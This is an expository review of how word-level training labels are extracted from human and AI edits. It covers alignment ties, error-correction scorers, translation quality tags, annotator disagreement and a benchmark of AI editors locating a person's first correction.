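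The third problem comes from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If it splits "2008" into "20" and "08", and the editor corrects the year to 2011, only "08" counts as wrong, which is sensible because the right answer also begins with "20". If it splits the years into "200" and "8" and into "201" and "1", both tokens of "2008" count as wrong. If it keeps years whole, a single token does. Human correctors also use units of their own. *Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Qorib and colleagues, 2023) describes annotators who mark only "ing" as wrong when they change "dancing" to "danced", so a program has to expand the mark to the whole word.

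Chinese has no spaces between words, which makes it harder to decide which units to compare. *Multilingual Grammatical Error Annotation* (Qiu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes a sentence in which a learner misspelled the last character of 为什么 ("why") and left out the verb. One way of dividing the text into words gives a single edit that leaves the first character, 为, alone. Another gives two edits, one of which replaces 为. The learner's sentence and the correction are the same in both cases, but 为 counts as an error only in the second.

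### How error-correction researchers dealt with ties

Grammatical error correction means correcting mistakes in a text, usually one written by a language learner. Researchers score a system by comparing its edits with those in a reference correction, so they need to know exactly which edits the system made.

In a 2011 competition called Helping Our Own, a system corrected "feeds word into PB-SMT pipeline" to "feeds a word into PB-SMT pipeline". The scoring program recorded the edit as inserting "a", but the reference listed it as replacing "word" with either "a word" or "words". The program therefore rejected the correction, even though the resulting text matched one of the annotators' two options.

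Dahlmeier and Ng (2012), in *Better Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, solved this with a scorer called MaxMatch. It keeps all the alignments with the lowest edit distance in the Levenshtein table, not just one, and arranges them as a network of possible edits. It then joins neighbouring edits to add longer ones, which may include up to two unchanged words. Any edit that matches the reference gets a large negative weight. In the example, replacing "word" with "a word" has a weight of −45, while every other edit has a weight between 1 and 3. The route with the lowest total weight is therefore the one with the most matches. When Dahlmeier and Ng rescored the competition, all five systems they tested gained. The best one went from 141 valid edits to 155, and its score rose from 21.1 to 23.0 without any change to its corrections.

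MaxMatch can break ties between alignments by choosing the one that best matches a reference. A program that labels a policy's tokens has only the original and the revision, so it needs another rule for choosing an alignment.

Felice, Bryant and Briscoe (2016), in *Automatic Extraction of Learner Errors in ESL Sentences Using Linguistically Enhanced Alignments*, took that reason from grammar. Inserting or deleting a word still costs 1, but the cost of a substitution depends on the words:

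$$\text{cost} = \text{lemma} + \text{part of speech} + \text{characters}$$

The first term is 0 if the words share a dictionary form and 0.499 if they don't. The second is 0 for the same part of speech, 0.25 for two different kinds of content word, such as a noun and a verb, and 0.5 otherwise. The third is the proportion of characters that differ. Replacing "eating" with "eaten" scores about 0.33, because only the spelling differs. The total is always below 2, so a substitution scores lower than a deletion plus an insertion.

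They also added a reordering operation, scored at one less than the number of words involved. Changing "often he" to "he often" then scores 1 instead of 2, which removes the three-way tie. But this produces one edit covering both words. Someone still has to decide whether moved words should count as wrong, and a training method that treats every edited word as a mistake would penalise both "often" and "he".

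### Where an error begins

People don't draw the boundaries of an edit consistently either. Felice and colleagues found that in two large collections of corrected learner texts, annotators who changed "has eating" to "was eating" sometimes marked one word as the error and sometimes both, even though the correction was the same.

These differences accounted for much of the apparent disagreement between programs and people. The researchers measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of a program's edits that match a person's with the share of the person's edits that the program finds. Plain Levenshtein alignment scored between 48% and 59% on four sets of human edits. After the researchers trimmed unchanged words from the ends of the human edits, its scores rose to between 60% and 63%. Adding grammatical information and a reordering operation to the alignment raised them to between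 67% and 72%.

Ten further rules join neighbouring changes that belong together, such as the two that turn "wide spread" into "widespread". Bryant, Felice and Briscoe (2017) report in *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction* that agreement reached 80% to 85% with these rules. Joining matters less for token labels than these figures suggest. It alters how many edits a program counts, but the rules never join changes across an unchanged word, so every word in a joined edit already counted as changed.

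Bryant and colleagues built the alignment and the joining rules into ERRANT, a toolkit that also uses about 50 rules to sort edits into 25 main types. Changing "was" to "is" in "He was asleep now" corrects a tense error, while changing "iss" to "is" in "He iss asleep now" corrects a spelling error. To score a system, ERRANT extracts the edits from the reference correction again with its own rules, so that their boundaries are drawn the same way as those of the system's edits.

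The program that compares the texts can change how competing systems score and rank. Bryant and colleagues rescored the 12 entries in a 2014 competition, and the leading system scored 37.3 under MaxMatch but 33.4 under ERRANT. They argue that MaxMatch inflates scores by choosing whichever edit boundaries produce the most matches and by merging nearby failures into one. When they replaced the hand-marked edits in the references with edits extracted by a program, the top two systems changed places under both scorers, though the effect on scores was not statistically significant overall.

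Later versions of ERRANT differ less. Qiu and colleagues rebuilt it with different language-processing software and ran both versions on the same system's corrections. The original found 4,228 edits and the new one 4,178, and the system scored 55.0 with both.

ERRANT's error types describe what changed, not whether it needed to, so a developer can't reliably separate mistakes from matters of taste by penalising spelling and tense errors and ignoring the rest. Bryant and colleagues list "speedily" to "quickly" as an example of an adverb edit and "color" to "colour" as an example of a spelling edit. "About" to "approximately" could well be labelled an adverb edit too. Five researchers rated at least 95% of ERRANT's types as good or acceptable in a sample of 200 edits, but they were judging only whether the type suited the edit.

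An evaluation can still treat extracted edits as facts. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) uses a prompt that gives an AI judge the edits ERRANT extracted from a minimal-edit reference and instructs it to treat them as "the ground-truth list of errors". The prompt also instructs the judge to disregard the amount of editing and treat rewrites as being as valid as minimal edits. The judge can therefore, in principle, accept a candidate that fixes the errors differently, but the list of errors still comes from one correction and one program.

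A language model can also extract the edits. Song, Krishna and colleagues (2023) used one in *GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models*, partly because ERRANT handles words that swap places nearby but not words that move further. They trained GPT-3.5 on 500 German sentence pairs with edits marked by hand, and it reached an F1 of 93% on 50 new pairs. Even then, models sometimes labelled a moved word as a deletion and an insertion. They also counted any linguistically meaningful set of edits as correct if it led to the right sentence. This suits their purpose of explaining errors to learners, but it leaves the ties unresolved for token-level rewards, because two equally acceptable sets of edits can mark different words as wrong.

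### Tags from corrected translations

Machine translation offers the closest precedent for edit labels. Researchers who wanted to train programs to predict which words of a translation were wrong got their labels from post-edits, which are machine translations that a person has corrected. *MLQE-PE* (2020), a widely used dataset, tags a translated word OK if it lines up with a word in the post-edit and BAD if the editor deleted or replaced it. It also tags the gaps between words, marking a gap BAD if the editor inserted something there. These gap tags record omissions, which the training methods in the previous section mostly don't.

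Tags on source words are less clear. *Extending Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Assistance* (2022) points out that a BAD tag there can mean that the word's translation is either wrong or missing.

The rule is still in use. *IndicQE-APE* (2026) applied it to 40,685 passages that had post-edits but no word tags, mostly to extend coverage of Indian languages. As a check, its developers also ran the rule on passages with published tags. The new tags correlated with the published ones at 0.963, where 1 means identical. That is very close, but a rule that depends only on the two texts should reproduce its own tags exactly, so some detail of the processing must have differed.

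A high correlation shows that two runs of the rule agree, but not that the BAD words were errors. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) allows a more informative comparison. Three new annotators rated translations into English that already had tags from post-edits, and highlighted the words that explained each rating. A word counted as an error if at least two of the three highlighted it.

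| Translation | Words tagged BAD from post-edits | Words that people marked as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian to English | 26% | 18% |
| Romanian to English | 22% | 13% |

Even if every word that people marked also had a BAD tag, about three in ten of the Estonian tags and four in ten of the Romanian ones would fall on words that most annotators left unmarked.

In one Romanian example, the machine wrote "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". The post-editor changed this to "On 20 August, the Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians". Most annotators marked "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal". The program tagged all ten words BAD, including "Serbian", "troops" and "pursuing", which the editor had kept. Fomicheva and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an operation for moving words. Working through the table by hand also shows a tie between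 an alignment that keeps those three words and one that replaces all ten words and inserts two more. Both take 12 operations, the smallest number possible, so the choice between them changes the tags on three of the ten words.

Some of the excess comes from the edits themselves rather than the program. Fomicheva and colleagues note that one error may require changes to several related words, as in the example of the dogs and their tails. A manual inspection of corrections in *Correct Me If You Can* (2020) found that post-editors also changed translations that were already adequate and fluent. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation Through the Lens of Annotators* (2025), the words one post-editor changed only modestly predicted those another changed, with an average F1 of around 0.4.

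Direct marking is also an imperfect standard. The annotators were told to highlight only the words needed to justify their score, and the majority vote removed any word that only one of them had marked. Both choices lower the count. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement on individual words was 0.67 for Romanian but only 0.45 for Estonian. *Correct Me If You Can* adds that people who can only highlight words cannot mark an omission or a wrong word order. Even so, the difference in the table is large and in the direction we would expect if edits changed more words than were wrong.

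### Does the marking rule affect the trained model?

The FIGA paper trained the same model with different rules for choosing which words to encourage and which to penalise. The scores below are averages over the seven measures described earlier. Alpaca's average before training was 31.7.

| Words encouraged | Words penalised | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Added words, found by edit distance | Removed words to which the model gave a probability above about 55% | 34.9 |
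| Added words, found by edit distance | None | 34.2 |
| Words that appear nowhere in the original (bag of words) | None | 32.7 |
| Words that ChatGPT named, with equal weights | None | 31.6 |
| Words that ChatGPT named, weighted by importance | None | 31.4 |
| Added words, found by edit distance | Removed words with a probability below about 55% | 29.3 |
| Added words, found by edit distance | All removed words | 28.1 |

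The bag-of-words and ChatGPT rules ran without a penalty, so the fair comparison is 34.2. The bag-of-words rule ignores position, so it misses the change when an editor moves "often" or adds a second "not" to an answer that already contains one. Ignoring position made the result 1.5 points worse, which suggests that alignment picks up something useful.

The two ChatGPT rules did even worse, leaving the model no better on average than before training. *Beyond Imitation* concludes that edit distance is good at finding the important words. But the weighted version also gave a weight of 0.3 to every word that ChatGPT did not mention. In a separate test, giving kept words that weight lowered FIGA's own average by 1.9 points. The equal-weight version did not have this problem, but it may have suffered from leaving out words that the revised sentence needs, even though they seem unimportant by themselves.

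TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, accounts for roughly 70% to 77% of the gap between edit distance and each of the three alternatives. The marking rules performed fairly similarly on the other measures.

Penalising every removed word had a much larger effect. The average fell to 28.1, well below the untrained model. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing gives about 25%, fell from 40.8 to 28.1. Wrong labels could explain some of the damage, since many of the removed words were probably harmless, but penalising some good synonyms should not reduce a model's score on a knowledge test almost to the level of guessing.

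The instability that led FIGA's researchers to add their filter is a likely cause. A model gives each possible token a raw score and then converts the scores into probabilities. When FIGA's loss penalises a token of probability $p$, the strength of the push on that token's raw score is proportional to

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

where $z$ is the raw score. For a token with a probability of 0.9 the push is 0.1, but for one with a probability of 0.01 it is 0.99. The penalty is therefore strongest on words that the model was already unlikely to write, and it doesn't fade as they become rarer. The filter at 55% removes these cases.

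The reversed filter, which penalised only the less likely words, fits this explanation. Its average was 29.3, almost as low as penalising everything, and its MMLU score was 30.2. All three versions took their labels from the same editor and the same alignment. Wrong labels could explain the pattern only if they were far more common among unlikely words, which is possible, but FIGA's researchers did not measure this. Penalising randomly chosen words of similar probability would help separate the two causes, because any damage could not come from the editor's judgement.

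## Do people agree on what needs correcting?

Even if a program identifies every changed word correctly, the labels depend on who did the editing. Researchers in grammatical error correction have measured this effect by giving the same sentences to several people to correct. The correctors mostly agreed about plurals and verb agreement but agreed much less about word choice. An editor of a chatbot's fluent prose probably has more word-choice decisions to make.

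### Ten people correct the same essays

In *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?* (2015), Bryant and Ng had ten people correct 50 essays (1,312 sentences) by students in Singapore who were not native speakers of English. All ten were native speakers of British English, and many had a background in language teaching, proofreading or linguistics. For each mistake, they marked the shortest faulty piece of text, corrected it and chose one of 28 categories. The researchers trained them to use the categories but mostly avoided telling them what to mark, to preserve individual differences.

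The annotator who edited most made 5,560 edits, and the one who edited least made 2,391. Differences in strictness don't fully explain this gap, because its size depended on the type of error. The first annotator made 755 preposition edits and the second made 211, but they made almost the same number of spelling and punctuation edits, 227 and 228. A third annotator made 780 spelling and punctuation edits.

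These differences affect how good a correction system appears to be. Researchers usually score systems with a measure called $F_{0.5}$:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P\,R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of the system's edits that match the annotator's, and recall, $R$, is the share of the annotator's edits that the system also made. The formula gives precision more weight. Bryant and Ng took the winning system from the 2014 competition that had used these essays and scored its output against each annotator separately. The competition's two official annotators produced the lowest and highest scores, 23.67 and 30.70. Precision ranged from 25% to 40%, although the system's corrections were the same every time.

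The researchers then scored people's corrections against other people's. When a sentence had several reference corrections, the scoring program used the one that gave the highest score.

| Reference corrections per sentence | Average person | Winning system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.9 | 28.2 |
| 2 | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| 5 | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| 9 | 72.6 | 53.5 |

A competent person therefore scores below 50 out of 100 against one other competent person. Bryant and Ng proposed judging systems against the human score of 72.6 instead of 100. Qorib and Ng (2022) used the same ten annotators in *Grammatical Error Correction: Are We There Yet?* and found that two newer systems passed the human score, with 78.6 and 80.9. But one of them left "The first place was gotting by us" unchanged. A system can beat the average person on this measure by sticking to corrections that most people make, even if it misses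 mistakes that anyone would notice.

Agreement also depended on the type of mistake. With nine references, people scored close to 90 on noun number and subject–verb agreement, and lowest on conjunctions, word order and word choice. Correcting a plural usually means adding or removing an "s", whereas a badly chosen word can have many good replacements. Changing "about" to "approximately" is a word-choice edit, a category in which one person's corrections are a poor guide to another's.

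### One sentence, ten versions

One student begins a sentence with "To put it in the nutshell" and goes on to argue that people "should have the obligation" to inform their relatives about "the genetic testing result". No two annotators corrected this sentence in the same way. The table shows how many annotators changed each word, ignoring capitalization. The last two columns give the labels that a comparison program would assign if annotator A1 or A7 were the only editor.

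| Words in the original | Annotators who changed them | Label from A1 | Label from A7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To put it | 3 of 10 | neutral | neutral |
| the (before "nutshell") | 9 of 10 | wrong | wrong |
| nutshell | 1 of 10 | neutral | neutral |
| have | 4 of 10 | wrong | neutral |
| the (before "obligation") | 6 of 10 | wrong | neutral |
| obligation | 4 of 10 | wrong | neutral |
| the (before "genetic") | 2 of 10 | wrong | neutral |
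| testing | 4 of 10 | wrong | neutral |
| result | 4 of 10 | wrong | neutral |

A1 changed seven words, replacing "have the obligation" with "be obliged" and the last phrase with "their genetic test results", while A7 changed only one. Altogether, the ten annotators removed or replaced 43 words, and 28 of those changes were to words that most of the group left alone.

In A1's version, "have" and the first "the" get the same yes-or-no label, though nine of the ten annotators changed "the" and four changed "have". A reward equal to minus the share of annotators who changed the word would keep the difference, giving −0.9 for "the" and −0.4 for "have". *TLCR* would produce these values if its classifier learned from all ten people's edits, since its penalty for a word equals the share of cases in which the word was removed. But all its edits came from GPT-4, so its penalties reflect one editor's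 habits.

More training data would not correct this. If each answer went to a randomly chosen member of the group, individual labels would vary, but their average over many similar sentences would approach the share of the group that favors each label. If A1 edits every answer, the average approaches A1's habits instead.

The share of annotators who changed each word can also hide their agreement that a phrase is wrong. One sentence in Bryant and Ng's poster about the same study reads, "Social media has been playing a vital important role in our lives today." Eight of the ten annotators corrected "vital important". Three deleted "vital" or changed it to "vitally", three deleted "important", and two put "and" or a comma between the words. The mistake lies in the combination, and no more than three people changed either word, so a rule that penalised only words changed by a majority would miss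 it.

### What agreement statistics measure

Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters for edits because most words stay unchanged. If two people each marked a random 10% of the words, they would agree on 82% of all words, mostly because both left a word alone. An observed agreement of 91% would then give a kappa of only 0.5.

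Bryant and Ng argue that kappa suits tasks with one right answer but is misleading for corrections. They cite an experiment by Tetreault and Chodorow, who deleted one preposition from each of 200 well-formed sentences and asked two native speakers to fill the gap. Kappa was only 0.7, but many of the mismatched answers were acceptable alternatives, so counting them as disagreement understates the speakers' reliability.

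People evidently differ about whether a sentence needs correcting as well as about how to correct it. Bryant and Ng also cite a study in which three people judged only whether each of 200 sentences was correct. Kappa for the three pairs was 0.16, 0.23 and 0.40, and alternative corrections cannot explain these low figures because the task did not involve correcting anything.

### More than a thousand corrections of a short sentence

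Corrections from ten people show only a small part of the variety. Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, took 52 sentences of at most 15 words from the same essays and collected 50 corrections of each from crowd workers. The workers were told to correct only where necessary and not for style. In an extreme case, "Other relatives may have the same possibilities to have such kind of disease", the 50 workers wrote 44 different versions, and the most common appeared four times.

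The researchers used an algorithm designed to count a gene's variants, including undiscovered ones, to estimate how many corrections they had not seen. It gave an average of about 1,351 corrections per sentence. About 74 of these were common enough to turn up at least once in a thousand attempts, and together they made up 75% of what people would write. More than 1,200 rare corrections made up the remaining 25%.

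Rare corrections might be bad ones, so the researchers asked three more people to judge whether the corrections were valid. They judged even the rarest valid 78% of the time. The figure of 1,351 is an extrapolation from 50 answers per sentence, and if a fifth of the rare versions are faulty, the number of valid ones is closer to 1,000, which is still far more than anyone could collect as references.

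An edit label on the original answer records only that someone changed a word, not what they changed it to, and people agree slightly more about labels than about corrections. Choshen and Abend simulated a perfect corrector by drawing its answers from the estimated range of human corrections. With 20 references per sentence, its text matched one of them about half the time. When only the positions of the changed words had to match, it did so 54% of the time with just ten references. This test is strict, because one extra changed word anywhere in the sentence counts as a mismatch, so agreement on individual words must be higher. Still, ten people's labels often fail to include the exact set of words that an eleventh would change.

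### When it pays to leave a mistake alone

Choshen and Abend argue that this variety teaches correction systems to ignore mistakes. Suppose a system suspects that a phrase is wrong, and it earns a reward if its output matches a reference. It will do better by leaving the phrase alone if

$$p_{\text{correct}} \cdot p_{\text{coverage}} < 1 - p_{\text{detect}}$$

On the left, $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability that the phrase is wrong and the system finds a valid correction, and $p_{\text{coverage}}$ is the probability that this correction is among the references. The right side is the probability that the phrase was fine, where $p_{\text{detect}}$ is the probability that it is wrong. Suppose $p_{\text{detect}}$ is 80%, $p_{\text{correct}}$ is 60% and $p_{\text{coverage}}$ is 30%. Changing the phrase then has an 18% chance of matching a reference, while there is a 20% chance that the phrase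 was fine. The system should therefore leave the phrase alone, even though it is probably wrong. Measures that put more weight on precision add a penalty for unmatched changes, which further favors leaving it alone.

Real systems behave in a way that is consistent with this account. Systems in the 2014 competition made 96% as many noun-number corrections as the human references, but only 15% as many corrections to the choice of verb, where there are many valid alternatives. This is only a correlation, and verb choice is also harder to correct. In a more direct test, the researchers took one system's 100 best suggestions for each sentence and picked the one that scored highest against the references. When they used more references, the suggestions they picked contained more changes.

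Training from edits differs from this because the editor usually revises the model's own text. Rozovskaya and Roth (2021), in *How Good (really) are Grammatical Error Correction Systems?*, measured how much that matters. For 100 sentences from each of four collections, they had people correct the system's output instead of the learner's original, and used the result as the reference. On one English collection, the system's score rose from 58.4 to 77.8, and the score for its tenth-best suggestions, which changed more words, rose from 34.9 to 71.3. Unusual wording had scored badly mainly because nobody had written the same thing independently, and annotators who started from that wording could keep much of it.

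The inequality therefore doesn't carry over directly to penalties drawn from a revision of the policy's own answer. If the editor changes only real mistakes, the policy can use any of a thousand valid wordings without being penalised, and $p_{\text{coverage}}$ no longer matters. But a related problem appears if the editor also changes acceptable text. Let $e$ be the probability that a phrase contains a mistake, $d$ the probability that the editor changes a faulty phrase and $s$ the probability that the editor changes an acceptable one. The chance of a penalty is

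$$e\,d + (1-e)\,s$$

Suppose the editor changes 90% of faulty phrases, and the policy can choose between two phrasings. Phrasing A is wrong 2% of the time, but the editor dislikes its style and changes it 30% of the time when it is fine. Phrasing B is wrong 10% of the time, and the editor changes it only 5% of the time when it is fine. The chance of a penalty is 31% for A and 13.5% for B, so training would push the policy towards B, which is five times as likely to be wrong. The policy would learn to write what its editor leaves alone, unlike a correction system, which learns to leave text alone. The size of this effect in practice depends on $s$, which has to be measured for each editor.

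Rewarding added words brings back the original inequality. If the editor replaces "about" with "approximately", FIGA rewards "approximately" but not other good choices such as "roughly" or "around". Coverage also matters again when a network trained on stored edits scores new answers, as in Xu and colleagues' method and *TLCR*. Nobody revises the new answer, so the network scores unfamiliar wording by its resemblance to past edits.

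### Several right answers, different standards and oversight

People's corrections can differ because a sentence has several good corrections, because the correctors apply different standards, or because someone missed a mistake. These causes affect edit labels differently, and researchers can partly separate them.

If correctors disagree because a sentence has several right corrections, they should accept each other's versions. Choshen and Abend's 78% suggests they usually do. In that case, an editor can be right that the sentence has a mistake, but the label can still mark a word as wrong that another good correction would have kept, as with "vital important".

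Standards for correction differ on what counts as a mistake. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) defines the goal of minimal editing as correcting only what is clearly erroneous, without making the text more fluent. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) describes fluency editing, which allows extensive rewording to make a text sound native. A learner's sentence from *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction* (Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues, 2016) shows the difference: "From this scope, social media has shorten our distance." A minimal edit only changes "shorten" to "shortened". A fluency edit also changes "scope" to "perspective" and "our distance" to "the distance between us".

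Sakaguchi and colleagues had experts and crowd workers make both kinds of edit to the Singapore essays, then counted how often two people wrote exactly the same correction.

| | Minimal edits | Fluency edits |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Two crowd workers | 21.8% | 5.9% |

Asking people for minimal edits more than doubled agreement, but even two experts usually corrected a sentence differently. In half of the cases where two people's corrections matched, both had left the sentence unchanged.

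Readers preferred the fluency edits, however. When crowd workers ranked versions of 300 sentences by grammar and preserved meaning, both sets of fluency edits ranked above every set of minimal ones. An editor that goes beyond clear mistakes may well produce text that people like better, and the revised answer can be a good example to learn from. But people would often dispute the label "wrong" on each replaced word, since another fluency editor would probably have replaced different words.

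Corrections still vary when people are asked to be conservative. Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2017), in *JFLEG*, had each sentence corrected four times, asking for versions that sounded natural but kept as much of the original as possible. For 36% of the sentences, at least two people gave the same correction. On average, though, the corrections of a sentence differed from each other by more characters than from the original.

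Discussion can bring raters' standards closer together. In *Evaluation of really good grammatical error correction* by Östling, Gillholm and colleagues (2023), two Swedish speakers rated the grammar of corrected sentences. After they discussed a first round, their agreement rose from 0.45 to 0.84 on a version of kappa that counts small disagreements less than large ones. Each round had only ten sentences, so the exact figures mean little, but such a large rise suggests that much of the initial disagreement was about how to apply the scale.

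The third cause, oversight, is the hardest to identify from corrections alone. One annotator left "in the nutshell" unchanged, and Bryant and Ng say this person may have tolerated the phrase or overlooked it. Some of Choshen and Abend's crowd workers were clearly careless. One corrected the sentence about relatives and disease by deleting "Other" but left the faulty "such kind of disease". Another wrote "may have be prone to".

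Asking the same person twice gives a better indication. Bryant and Ng cite a study of translation judgements in which people agreed with their own earlier answers with a kappa of about 0.6. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a rater's condition while working shifts the labels systematically. If so, adding more raters who work under the same conditions would not cancel the error. A careless change, like the deletion of "Other", penalises a good word, whereas an overlooked mistake usually leaves a faulty word with a neutral label, which only weakens the training signal.

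### Using disagreement as information

People disagree about chatbot responses for a similar mixture of reasons. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared each pair of responses. By their criteria, preferences diverged in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In the samples of these cases that they read, the most common reason was length, a factor in around 40% of cases. Other reasons included formatting, taste and prompts that could mean more than one thing. Mistakes in a response played a part in 14% of the sampled cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. Raters may have missed these mistakes or weighed them differently.

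Standard reward models do not reflect such divisions. Developers commonly reduce the ratings to a majority vote before training, and Zhang and colleagues found that the resulting models favoured one response about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed. One widely used model gave the chosen response an 84% chance of being preferred when raters agreed on it, and 76% when most raters had called the pair a tie. The researchers then trained models on every rater's answer to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. These models were considerably better at identifying the pairs that divide people. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) continues this work with models that predict both an average reward and its spread.

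*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition between research teams, tested two common ways to learn from disagreement. A model can predict what share of people would choose each label, or which label a particular person would choose. For edits, the shares would resemble the column of counts for the nutshell sentence. A prediction for a particular person would be that A1 would replace "have", or that A7 would not. Predictions of this kind could be useful in a writing assistant that adapts to its user.

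Combining whole corrections is harder than combining labels. *A Formal Framework for Fluency-based Multi-Reference Evaluation in Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) points out that averaging scores over separate references ignores how the references relate to each other. Word labels have the same problem. Changing "have" only makes sense together with changing "obligation", so penalties based on a separate share for each word can discourage one change but not the other, even though nobody would make only one.

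In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (the German word means "end in itself"), Shanshan Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Barbara Plank (2025) argue that variety in human judgement is worth preserving for its own sake, and that datasets should include each person's answers. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, warns that forcing a consensus turns cultural differences into statistical noise. Both positions depend on telling legitimate differences from mistakes. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) also draws this distinction, and lists misunderstood instructions and inattention among the sources of error. In practice the two are often hard to tell apart, as with the untouched nutshell.

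Time is another obstacle. At the reported pace of 45 minutes per essay, ten annotators would need about 375 hours in total to correct Bryant and Ng's 50 essays, which contain about 30,000 tokens.

### The case for a single standard

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between surveying people's beliefs and asking people to apply one written rule. A company that moderates posts under a published policy needs the second approach rather than a record of every opinion, because its model should treat similar posts alike. A written rule also helps with quality control. If annotators disagree, either someone has misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, and either problem can be fixed. And people outside the project can read the rule and object to it.

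Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions affect people's labels. They divided 60 people into three groups and asked each group to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal feeling | 74% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, while the short definition made no difference. But agreement does not show that the guidelines were right. Whoever writes them chooses which belief everyone else applies, and the researchers acknowledge that this can exclude minority views. Guidelines also never cover every case, so people use their own judgement for the rest.

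A single standard seems easy to defend for facts, spelling and grammar. It also suits work with an agreed set of principles, such as the behavioural therapy that Lai and colleagues used. It is harder to defend for length and formatting, where Zhang and colleagues found that raters had different tastes, and probably for the choice between synonyms. Even where tastes differ, a chatbot has to give one answer. Shanshan Xu and colleagues accept that some situations require a single decision, and suggest following courts, which issue one binding ruling and also publish the dissenting opinions. A developer training a model on edits could similarly choose one revision for it to imitate and reduce the penalty on words that other editors would have kept.

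Röttger and colleagues are most critical of datasets that neither record the range of opinion nor apply a stated rule. A set of edit labels can easily become such a dataset. An instruction to make minimal changes that improve a response is closer to the short definition in their experiment than to the detailed guidelines. A single AI editor might still apply a standard quite consistently, but if the developer has never written it down, users can't read it or argue with it.

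## Does an AI editor change the words a person would change?

In the most direct test so far, AI editors usually did not change the words a person would change. Nine recent AI models looked for the first unacceptable word in answers that a person had corrected, and the best model chose the same place as the person about a quarter of the time. Some disagreement about where to start is normal, since people who corrected similar answers chose the same place only 31% of the time. The models also changed many answers that a person had accepted, which is a bigger problem for edit labels. Language models also make unnecessary changes when they correct grammar, and an instruction to edit minimally reduces these changes but does not eliminate them.

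### Correcting one token at a time

The test uses data from onPanda, a tool with which annotators at StepFun, a Chinese AI company, correct a model's answers. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *onPanda*, describe how it works:

1. A model answers a prompt, and the annotator reads the answer from the beginning.
2. At the first inappropriate token, the annotator picks a substitute from the 20 tokens that the model rated most likely there, or types a different one.
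3. The tool deletes everything after the correction, and the model continues from that point.
4. The annotator reads on and repeats the process until the answer is acceptable.

In one example, an annotator changed "triangles" to "shapes", which was on the model's list. The model then began to write "parallelogram", so the annotator typed "trapezoid" instead.

This procedure avoids two problems that affect comparison programs. Two texts always have a single first point of difference, so alignments can't tie. And if an annotator changes "The dogs" to "The dog", the model rewrites the rest of the sentence, so "chase" and "their" don't get labelled wrong just because they have to agree with the new subject.

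The labels still aren't purely human, because the model has some influence over which words people notice and what they replace them with. The tool colours each token by the probability the model gave it, and one annotator reported checking the low-probability tokens first. In StepFun's work on images, annotators took about three-quarters of their replacements from the model's list.

The corrected answers stay close to the model's own writing. In StepFun's accepted answers, the model generated 97.0% of the tokens, while annotators picked 2.1% from the list and typed 0.9%. Yang and colleagues also ran a trial in which three annotators corrected answers to 21 prompts, either with onPanda or by editing the text freely. Perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability, rose by 36% with free editing and by less than 1% with onPanda. The median time per answer was 681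 seconds with free editing and 330 with onPanda. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested whether training on the corrections improves a model.

### What the models did with 2,126 answers

StepFun released 7,491 of its annotation sessions, mostly in Chinese and all involving images. The benchmark comes from 652 of them and contains the final answer annotators accepted in each, plus 1,474 earlier versions they had judged not good enough.

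For each case, a model receives the prompt and one version of the answer. It must either accept the answer or quote a short span starting at the first error and supply a replacement. A program applies the replacement and finds the first token that changed. The correction counts as a match only if both the position and the new token match the annotator's.

| Model | Output in a usable format | Left an accepted answer alone | Found the annotator's first error | Matched place and replacement |
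|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.96% | 53.37% | 15.26% | 10.18% |
| Step-3.7-Flash | 78.83% | 40.09% | 5.81% | 3.32% |
| Step-5-Preview | 95.63% | 32.21% | 16.42% | 9.77% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 92.41% | 26.40% | 18.47% | 10.59% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.58% | 26.23% | 9.57% | 5.70% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 93.77% | 20.40% | 17.37% | 10.99% |
| GPT-6 | 99.65% | 17.38% | 24.46% | 15.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.98% | 16.56% | 19.95% | 13.09% |
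| Doubao-Seed-2.1-pro | 99.01% | 9.66% | 21.64% | 13.70% |

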